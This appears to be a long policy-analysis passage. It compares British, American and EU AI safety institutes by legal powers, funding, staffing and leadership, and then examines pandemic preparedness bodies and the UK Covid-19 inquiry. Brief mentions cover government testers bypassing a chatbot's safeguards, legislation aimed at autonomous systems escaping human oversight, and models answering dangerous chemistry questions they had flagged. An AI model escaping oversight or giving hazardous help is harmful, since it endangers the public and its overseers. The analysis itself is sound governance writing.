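British ministers moved away from binding rules for a while, then back towards them. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, and the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By July her answer had changed. Asked directly about statutory powers, she said that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd repeated the phrase to the Lords in October, and Kanishka Narayan used it again in April 2026, adding that AISI's role was [to build an evidence base for government decisions](Parallel Parliament).

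Regulating at the point of use means the medicines regulator handles AI in medicine and the financial regulator handles AI in banking. This works well for a faulty diagnostic tool, but it leaves nobody in charge of a general-purpose model before release, when the model has no particular use yet. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when testers found harms. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group praised AISI's technical ability but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action.

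In September 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, a committee chair asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published by UK Parliament. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and senior officials. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* 36 days later.

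Five of the ten gaps the committee identified concern what the state can find out. Nobody has a statutory right of access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, developers need not produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Three concern control. Rules on internal use, training and containment are weak, there is no power to restrict or halt deployment, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights. The last two are the lack of any definition of acceptable harm and the difficulty of holding anyone liable. Giving AISI an unlimited right to inspect models would leave most of these gaps open.

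The committee thought a single law would not be enough and wanted targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also admitted the difficulty that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

The government had already begun to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect services such as hospitals and utilities from cyberattack. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would explore using the bill to cover serious AI incidents, near misses and the risk of autonomous systems escaping human oversight. A week later they tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance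 protections against AI cyber threats* reported that consultation with industry would follow, along with secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an Act.

The clearest public account of the amendment comes from an opponent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the government could use these powers by treating the model's developer as a critical supplier. If Smith's account is right, the amendment would fill much of the gap in access, at least for models that essential services use. It might not cover unreleased models or chatbots that only consumers use. The government would hold the powers, and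 AISI would presumably do the testing on its behalf.

Smith objected that ministers had introduced a major power at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate. The complaint is fair, and familiar in the history of these bodies. Ministers proposed compulsory access 1,082 days after AISI's founding, then took one week to go from exploring the idea to tabling a clause. If the details prove badly chosen, this episode will be a clearer example of a cost of speed than the founding of AISI.

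Her other objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation delays them. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Britain had no law on frontier models at the time. Something else must explain the 7%, perhaps data protection law or the companies' commercial priorities. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to what a frontier law might add, though it also reflects every other difference between the two markets.

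The bill was still not law by 5 December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Under the wider bill, the organisations it covers would have to send the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. AISI may therefore have to rely on those bodies to learn of an incident. Telecompaper also reported that the government wants to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would exclude Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all founding members of the institutes' network.

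Andy Burnham's proposals go further than the bill but have no legal text yet. In the transcript that Byrne published, the Prime Minister asked for human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and a commitment to using AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. There they would also see internal use and training. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed, but he did not say they had agreed to his terms.

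### The case for keeping AISI out of enforcement

Many supporters of new powers still do not want AISI to hold them. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute founded by the former prime minister, fears that they would damage AISI's technical standing, and there are practical reasons for concern. A developer that trusts its examiners may give them an unreleased model, a version without safeguards and access to the engineers who built it, but it might give a regulator only what the law requires. Scientists who leave a laboratory to do research in government may be less willing to join an inspectorate. The tests are also immature. Ministers acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities, and an inspector needs more certainty to defend a decision in court than a researcher needs to report a worrying result.

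The disagreement with AISI's critics is narrower than it looks. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a separate regulator, which would leave AISI free to concentrate on science. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that a regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, and describes a debate over whether to create one soon or wait for a later bill, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. Waiting is risky if models improve faster than Parliament legislates, but rules written early, around today's tests, may be out of date within a year.

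The hardest problem with this division of labour is that a regulator would still need AISI's results, so companies might be less open with AISI, knowing that its findings could lead to an order against them. The American precedent is somewhat encouraging, because companies kept submitting designs to the reactor committee after its reports became public, though they had to if they wanted to build. A British statute could likewise make access for AISI compulsory while leaving the power to stop a release with another body.

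It could not settle what happens when another government objects, as the White House did in September 2026. A company facing both a British order and an American request would still have to decide which to follow.

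## Budgets, staff and leadership: what administrative records show

Budgets, pay scales and personnel announcements can reveal strengths and weaknesses that founding documents don't. By 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff but no legal power over any company. The White House pandemic office, established by an act of Congress, looked stronger in its founding documents but had only two employees. Administrative records also help to date a weakness by showing whether a budget was small from the first year or shrank later, and so whether the founders or their successors are responsible.

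### Britain: scientists on special pay

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, the science ministry employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State. Eleven months later, Hogarth wrote in the institute's fourth progress report that it had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute kept growing through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026.

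The £100 million that ministers announced in April 2023 was start-up money. In the institute's founding paper that November, they promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money and later spending reviews agreed. The AI Security Institute now puts its budget at £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so the annual figure understates the resources its scientists can use. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported total government backing of £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at the current budget.

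Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, far more than most civil servants with similar experience. The institute's job advertisements have split this into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. More than half of a top researcher's pay depends on an exception to the normal scale, which a later minister could presumably end for new recruits without asking Parliament. Ministers probably made the exception because they were in a hurry to staff the institute, so haste seems to have made it stronger in this respect.

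Even £145,000 is far less than the multimillion-dollar packages that many recruits gave up, according to the New York Times, for what some call a government "tour of duty". Many of the institute's leaders come from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

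Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion, so the sale must have cost him a great deal. Selling shares deals with an investor's conflict, but it does less about a researcher on a tour of duty who expects to work for a laboratory again and has reason to stay on good terms with it. The civil service's general rules can delay or restrict an official's next job, but they cannot remove that expectation.

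AISI's results are some evidence of its independence. Its testers have found serious safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, and in the spring of 2026 they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Companies have reason to welcome these findings, though, because they get free expert testing and can fix the flaws before criminals find them. A finding that stopped a product launch would be better evidence, but AISI has no power to stop one.

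Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became AISI's interim director in September 2025 and still had that title in summer 2026. AISI continued to hire and publish, probably because its chair and senior scientists stayed.

The reliance on industry recruits dates from the founding, but speed did not cause it. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the laboratories and a few universities knew how to test a frontier model, and training civil servants to do it would have taken years, so no alternative was available.

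### Brussels: a head start on ordinary pay

The European Commission gave itself longer to recruit. In May 2024, more than two years before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission planned for over 140 staff. In 2025 it reported more than 125. Both figures predate those powers, so they cannot show whether the office was ready on that date.

They also overstate how many people could work on enforcement. The Commission built the office largely from an existing directorate, and only two of its five original units dealt with compliance and safety. The others supported research, promoted innovation or looked for socially useful applications of AI.

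The Commission advertised its posts for technology specialists as contract jobs under the EU's general staff rules, which set pay by grade and experience and have no special scale for people whom AI laboratories want to hire. Such contracts normally cannot last more than six years. Applicants normally need to be citizens of a member state, a rule that generally excludes British researchers, including those around Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, where AISI recruits. The Commission makes up part of the shortfall with outside expertise. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and it can consult a panel of up to 60 independent scientists.

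These limits come from staff rules decades older than the office. If the office turns out to have too few engineers to examine a developer's source code, haste will be a poor explanation for the shortage, because the Commission had about two and a half years between creating it and using its powers.

### The US centre: a small budget from the start

For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on the US centre, in a statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The centre has no guaranteed minimum, and its $10 million ceiling is the same one Congress set in 2024, in the first budget after the centre was founded. President Biden then asked for nearly $50 million more for 2025, but Congress mostly extended existing spending. The centre's budget has therefore been small under both Biden and Trump.

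Published comparisons with Britain differ because they count different money. ABC News put AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's allocation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times the centre's funding, because it counted about $15 million for the centre. The extra $5 million is half of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading government computing. The centre is spreading the loan over two years. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which would mean the centre had a few dozen people.

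Congress could have found more money for the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented to the agency's advisers, shows that NIST's total budget rose from $1.157 billion to $1.847 billion in a year, while its own research budget fell by $13.25 million. About $663 million of the new money was for outside projects and buildings chosen by members of Congress, more than sixty times the most NIST could spend on the centre.

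Haste may explain the shortage in the first year, since the Commerce Department announced the institute before Congress had given it any money, though it could have asked for an appropriation first. But the shortage has lasted through the several budgets Congress has passed since then.

Pay does not explain the difference from Britain either. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says federal salaries reach about $250,000, though it also criticises slow hiring. The highest ordinary AISI salary is worth about $195,000. Both are far below what the laboratories pay, but the American centre still attracted people such as Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI and became the centre's head of AI safety. It could afford fewer such people than AISI.

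A small centre can borrow capacity from companies. In February 2025 the centre agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a firm that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, which came out 20 months later. It has 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale tested about 30 models, which averaged around 50% accuracy, and the best scored about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it.

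The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale built much of the test. This is a sensible use of $10 million, but it raises a question about conflicts of interest like the one Hogarth faced. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale has kept the questions private so that no developer can train a model on them, and customers have to trust it to withhold them from Meta, its largest shareholder, too.

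Some Republicans agree that the centre needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told lawmakers in January 2026 that it would benefit from them, and Representative Jay Obernolte put the need at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Obernolte's bill caps its funding at $20 million. He withdrew a larger figure in committee, saying he was unsure of the right amount, but Transformer's sources pointed to a House rule that bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both explanations may be true, but it would be easier to raise a procedural ceiling next year than to resolve a real disagreement about how much the centre needs.

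### Two directors in four months

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ on why. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing his paperwork, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms.

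Burns's career was public knowledge, so if the Post was right, Commerce had probably not cleared its choice with the White House. That would be a failure of vetting rather than of the centre's design. But the design left Burns unprotected, because the centre exists by the department's decision and officials could remove him without explaining themselves to Congress.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told reporters the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If so, the department had replaced a permanent director with a temporary one while the government was arguing over how to control the most capable models. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, became the centre's acting head. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no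 permanent director 111 days after the resignation.

Vacancies matter partly because someone has to argue for the centre's findings. Transformer reported that the centre had apparently tested a restricted Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But the results seemed to have had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among White House staff, Cabinet members and business leaders with access to the President. The U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, which asked about access to advanced models, went to three Cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, but not to the centre's acting head.

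### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models, according to press reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June and connected the reports to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June (Budd, 2026). The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

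A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, which is a good reason for secrecy. Budd accepted that the intelligence agencies had a role and asked only that findings be published as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public work had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

In August, Khanna (2026) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. He asked Lutnick to justify three reported actions: ousting two directors, removing documentation about testing agreements with companies, and blocking the publication of assessments. His most specific complaint was that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly did not cover whether the models repeated Communist Party talking points,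 although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to evaluate this.

The centre continued to publish some work, although the broadest reports suggested it had stopped altogether. NIST lists among the centre's releases a joint assessment with AISI and evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August, the day after Khanna's letter. The centre has also issued guidance on responding to AI incidents and a draft on measuring how much a model helps its user, which is open for comment until February 2027.

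However, every model NIST has named in those summaries since the start of 2025 is Chinese. An American hospital or bank can therefore read the government's findings about a Chinese model but finds no comparable public result for the American model it is more likely to buy. In 2024 the same centre published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its founders had the staff and agreements to do that, so the lack of comparable reports since then comes from later decisions.

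### Closer to the White House

Reuters reported that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre. This was around the time of Burns's removal. The plan to move three of the centre's officials to the White House became public on 12 October. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings about cybersecurity and biological weapons in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such judgements. Others thought being closer to the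 President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The argument for keeping experts close to decision-makers has some support, because the centre's tests had little influence when the decision-makers worked elsewhere. Britain also keeps its experts close to those in power. Leung advises the Prime Minister while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, and AISI's letter on AI companies using AI to build their next models reached Andy Burnham directly. While working this closely with government, AISI has continued to publish findings about American models, including results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the model was announced, although it keeps much of its work private.

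The informality of the American arrangement is more concerning than the distance between two offices. The spending law for 2026 forbids the agencies it covers from reorganising their activities except as it provides, and requires 45 days' notice of staff cuts. An informal request to report to someone else may fall outside such rules. Such a request also leaves auditors little to examine if a finding later turns out to be missing or softer than the scientists wrote it. The Associated Press did not identify any finding that officials had altered, but outsiders would have trouble noticing a change because the centre publishes no assessments of American models.

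It is too early to expect the promised money. Congress set the $10 million limit in January, months before the reported move, so an unchanged budget this autumn does not show whether closeness helps. The next appropriation will be a fairer test.

When the AI model Mythos appeared, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and financial officials called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. Officials had to improvise because the government had given its testing centre, by then more than two years old, too few people and too little authority to take charge. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued for building up the centre so that the government is not surprised again.

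### Pandemic offices inside the White House

American presidents have more experience bringing in close advisers on pandemic risk than on AI risk. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, President Obama's National Security Council staff set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, which had no statute of its own. The council's staff coordinate defence, diplomacy and intelligence for the President, so the directorate could bring together officials from several departments.

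The Trump administration dissolved the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefence in May 2018, during a reorganisation by the national security adviser, John Bolton. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left, and the remaining staff moved to other directorates. Covid-19 appeared in China about nineteen months later. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued in 2020 that closing it had slowed the government's response. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate for biodefence and weapons of mass destruction, replied that the same work had continued with less duplication.

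Neither of them could show what the original office would have done. Some of the worst American failures of early 2020, such as the faulty test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened in agencies that a small White House staff could have pressured but not run. The closure removed a senior official whose only job was epidemics. That probably mattered most in January and February 2020, when many others in government had reasons to ignore the threat.

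President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to lead it. Earlier, Bill Clinton had created a health security post on the council staff in 1998, George W. Bush had abolished it in 2001 and revived the function after that autumn's anthrax attacks, and Obama's advisers had folded it into other offices in 2009. Presidents have tended to create these posts after a frightening outbreak and close them when they want a smaller or tidier staff. How quickly the directorate was set up has little to do with this, since the next president could have closed even a carefully designed one.

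Congress tried to make the arrangement more durable. A law that Biden signed on 29 December 2022 created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy within the President's executive office. The White House announced its opening 204 days later, on 21 July 2023, with Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general, as its first director. The office took over work from the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox.

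Friedrichs left when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump brought in Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long experience in biodefence, to run biosecurity from the National Security Council staff, but Parker resigned that July. By SEJ's count, the statutory office's staff fell from 15 in 2024 to two in 2026. The office opened with a director, a staff and legal duties, and lost most of its people only under a later administration. Congress can hold hearings or complain, but the Act sets no penalty for a president who leaves the office unstaffed.

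The example applies to Obernolte's bill to put the US centre into law, because authorising $20 million a year would allow Congress to spend that amount but not require it to. A minimum in the annual budget, like the one that already protects NIST's wider AI research, would do more to keep scientists in their jobs. But Congress would have to renew it every year, and the administration would still have to hire the scientists.

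## Inquiries and audits: pandemic preparedness bodies in Britain, Canada and the European Union

Staff counts show that most of the White House pandemic office's employees left, but nobody has had to explain under oath what work stopped when they left. In Britain, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, questioned ministers and civil servants under oath about the meetings they stopped holding and the plans they left unfinished before 2020. Public auditors in Britain, Canada and the European Union have examined some of the same issues with narrower powers.

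### What an inquiry and an audit can compel

In Britain a minister sets up a statutory inquiry, appoints its chair and fixes its terms of reference. Under the Inquiries Act 2005 the chair can order people to hand over documents or give evidence on oath, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. This power also applies to the government. In 2023 the Cabinet Office asked the High Court to overturn Hallett's demand for unredacted messages belonging to Boris Johnson, the prime minister during the pandemic, and lost. An inquiry cannot convict anyone or award damages, and ministers do not have to follow its recommendations.

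*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), which covers preparedness, the first stage of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, draws on more than 100,000 documents and the oral evidence of 68 witnesses. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia chose commissions of experts instead. Hallett accepts that such commissions may be quicker and cheaper, but most cannot make political leaders testify. The British report appeared four and a half years after Covid-19 reached the country, and another pandemic could have started in that time.

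The Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs Britain's National Audit Office, is an officer of the House of Commons and does not answer to ministers. His staff have a legal right to see the documents they reasonably need and to ask officials to explain them. They check departments' accounts every year and study whether departments spend money well. A committee of MPs can then question the official responsible. But the law does not let the auditors question the merits of a policy's objectives, so they can more easily show that a department failed to finish a plan than that it planned for the wrong disease. Canada's Auditor General works under similar rules.

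Hindsight is a risk for both, because an investigator who knows that a coronavirus came will notice every old memorandum about coronaviruses, though the same officials were also reading about floods, cyberattacks and terrorism. Hallett had to warn people before she criticised them and consider their replies. She also agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of that size caused by an unknown pathogen. Relying on documents written before the outbreak is the better protection. If officials wrote in 2016 that the country needed a quarantine plan, an investigator can ask in 2024 what happened to it without relying on hindsight.

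A mild outbreak can lead investigators to overrate a country's preparations. Deirdre Hine reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic and called it "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett thought the pandemic had given governments a false sense of security.

### Exercise Cygnus and a board limited to influenza

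British officials rehearsed for two diseases in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly illness caused by a coronavirus. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation at home.

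The Department of Health never assigned those actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant told the inquiry that officials had partly pursued some of them, but they did not complete the paper on South Korea or the quarantine plan. The association that represents English and Welsh councils learned of the exercise only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry.

Exercise Cygnus, in October, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, and the exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The virus was already widespread by then, so participants could not practise stopping it. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme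 demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that care homes would need a great deal of support if hospitals moved patients into them to free beds.

In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, and other ministers discussed pandemic flu in a subcommittee of the National Security Council. They agreed to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" for controlling transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work the next month, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its April work plan covered surge capacity in hospitals and social care, handling of the dead, staff absence in essential industries, a draft emergency law and public communications. It did not include any of the three things the ministers had agreed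 to do.

The board's mandate therefore covered only influenza and dealt mostly with the consequences of a pandemic that nobody would try to stop. Both limits came from older thinking. The government's 2011 strategy described an attempt to stamp out pandemic flu as "a waste of public health resources and capacity", according to Civil Service World's *Government was not prepared enough for Covid pandemic, NAO finds*. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer at the time of Cygnus, later said that the public health agency had told the government to expect influenza and did not believe anyone could stop it. She regretted not pressing for a coronavirus in the exercise. Influenza was a sensible first priority, and Hallett accepts that it is still the biggest predictable threat, but she objects that it effectively crowded out everything else.

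Neglect soon slowed the board's work. In August 2017 the director of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit told the National Security Adviser that the board's programme lacked resources. The next spring, ministers moved the deadline from early 2018 to early 2019. The board then did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for a no-deal Brexit under Operation Yellowhammer. It met again on 23 January 2020, the day China sealed off Wuhan. The ministerial subcommittee that had asked for the board never met after February 2017. By June 2020 the British government had completed eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

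Scotland had its own flu board, which also stopped meeting for several months because of Yellowhammer or because officials were unavailable. Yet when the pandemic arrived, only eight of the 22 lessons were incomplete there. The comparison is loose because the dates differ and officials may have used different standards for calling a task finished, but it suggests that preparations for a no-deal exit cannot explain all the delay in London. Hallett concluded that the British board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

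Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister in those years, testified by contrast that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other work. Officials also understood supply chains better and had larger stocks of important medicines. These were advantages, but they did not give Britain a system for testing people and tracing their contacts.

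The limits of the board's original mandate and its later neglect left different gaps in Britain's preparations. Plans for surge capacity in hospitals and care homes were on the board's list, but officials had not finished them when the pandemic began. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's third report, *We coped, but only just* (2026), shows how much that capacity mattered. In it, Hallett concludes that healthcare systems "came close to collapse". Mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine were never on the list, so even if the board had finished every task on time, there would still have been nothing of that kind to expand.

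Hallett's seventh report, published on 19 November 2026, deals with those missing systems. British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020, but the authorities halted widespread community testing by March because they lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Policymakers then had little information on how the virus was spreading when they needed it most.

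The flu board could clearly have had a wider mandate, because participants in Exercise Alice had already asked for a quarantine plan and a way to expand testing. The omission did harm in the spring of 2020. But there is no evidence that ministers limited the board to influenza because they were in a hurry. They set it up about five months after Cygnus, with no outbreak under way. The closest sign of time pressure is that the Department of Health put a study of quarantine in East Asia on hold in 2016, during what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". That was due to a shortage of staff in a quiet year, before the board existed. On this evidence, the mandate was narrow because of a mistaken assumption, and the work was left unfinished through neglect.

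Because of this neglect, the government had no system to expand and had to build mass testing and tracing in haste during the emergency. It then decided to build a new agency around them.

### An agency founded in mid-pandemic

On 18 August 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the government would break up Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling infectious disease. A new body, which became the UK Health Security Agency, would combine the agency's work on infections with NHS Test and Trace, the programme that ministers had started that spring. Many public health specialists objected to reorganising the service before the next winter wave.

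Hancock told the inquiry that Public Health England had refused to use private laboratories although everyone could see that testing had to expand massively. Duncan Selbie, the agency's chief executive, said that mass testing had never been its job. He said its role was to develop a test for a new disease and pass it to laboratories, mostly in the health service, and that it considered a few hundred cases a large number. The two accounts are compatible, but if Selbie was right about the agency's role, ministers could have widened its mandate without abolishing it.

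The UK Health Security Agency was created on 1 April 2021 and took over its full work on 1 October. In the National Audit Office's *DHSC annual report and accounts 2021-22*, the Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, issued a disclaimer of opinion on the agency's first accounts, which means that he could not get enough evidence to judge whether the figures were right. A disclaimer is worse than a qualified opinion, in which an auditor accepts the accounts apart from particular problems. The last disclaimer of this kind was in 2006, according to Civil Service World's *UKHSA condemned by MPs for staggering financial failings*.

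The auditors found basic things missing:

- The agency had no board and no audit committee throughout 2021–22. The first non-executive directors arrived on 28 April 2022, and the audit committee first met formally that July.
- Staff did not properly reconcile the agency's records with its bank accounts during its first six months of operation.
- The agency could not support figures for £794 million of stock and £1.5 billion of unpaid liabilities that it had inherited from Test and Trace, or for £254 million of stockpiled goods from Public Health England.
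- Temporary staff filled many posts, including senior ones, and turnover was high.

Davies also criticised the Department of Health and Social Care for passing on records it knew were in poor order and then doing too little to help. The department was old and well staffed, yet it could not count five billion items of the same kind of stock, bought for £2.9 billion, that were sitting in containers. Much of the accounting failure therefore came from emergency buying in 2020, not from the agency being new. The agency's newness does explain the missing board, since a government normally appoints the directors of a new body before giving it billions of pounds.

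Of the pandemic bodies, this agency provides the strongest evidence that speed did harm. A better arrangement was available, because the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had published guidance on governing such organisations. The auditors' disclaimer exposed the weakness on a known date. The evidence of time pressure is good but indirect. The agency introduced a new accounting system with temporary staff while it was fighting a pandemic, but Davies did not report that anyone had considered appointing a board in time and decided against it. Ministers also had more than seven months between the announcement and the agency's legal start, and another six before it was fully operational, so some of the failure looks like inattention.

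Davies again disclaimed an opinion on the accounts the following year, partly because he could not rely on the opening figures, according to the National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care accounts 2022-23*. For 2023–24 he gave a qualified opinion, and the National Audit Office credited the agency with significant improvements. The damage was temporary and mostly financial. The auditors did not find that the agency had lost the ability to investigate an outbreak, which would have been a more worrying failure.

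Reorganisation can also cause a less visible loss of knowledge. Britain's Health Protection Agency wrote up the lessons of SARS in 2005, including the finding that contact tracing and isolation could control such an outbreak without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment. Public Health England replaced that agency in 2013, and the UK Health Security Agency replaced Public Health England in 2021. Hallett blames frequent changes of personnel for the loss of institutional memory. A single lasting agency might not have retained the 2005 lessons either, but two replacements in less than a decade almost certainly made it harder to do so.

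### Recommendations, replies and another exercise

Hallett's ten recommendations included a Cabinet-level committee on emergencies in each government, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and a new independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. She wanted governments to publish the findings of every exercise within three months and an action plan within six. The statutory body would advise and consult but could not give orders, which makes sense because ministers already had the power to act and failed to use it. Even without the power to give orders, a better-protected adviser could have told Parliament in 2018 that the flu board was behind schedule.

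The governments replied in January 2025. British ministers published a Resilience Action Plan that July. In their March 2026 response to Hallett's second report, they wrote that they had already made significant changes to their crisis structures. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, replaced the influenza strategy of 2011.

The new exercise, Pegasus, was also broader than Cygnus. According to Parallel Parliament, it took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, with the three days covering in turn the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm. Participants therefore had to consider containment, which Cygnus had skipped. The organisers chose an enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Thousands of people from all four UK nations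 took part.

Some old complaints returned before the main exercise began. Seventeen of the local resilience forums, in which emergency services and councils plan together, joined a preparatory tabletop exercise called Solaris. Their feedback included complaints of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Ministers did hear from more of the people who would have to carry out the plans than they had in Cygnus, in which only eight forums took part.

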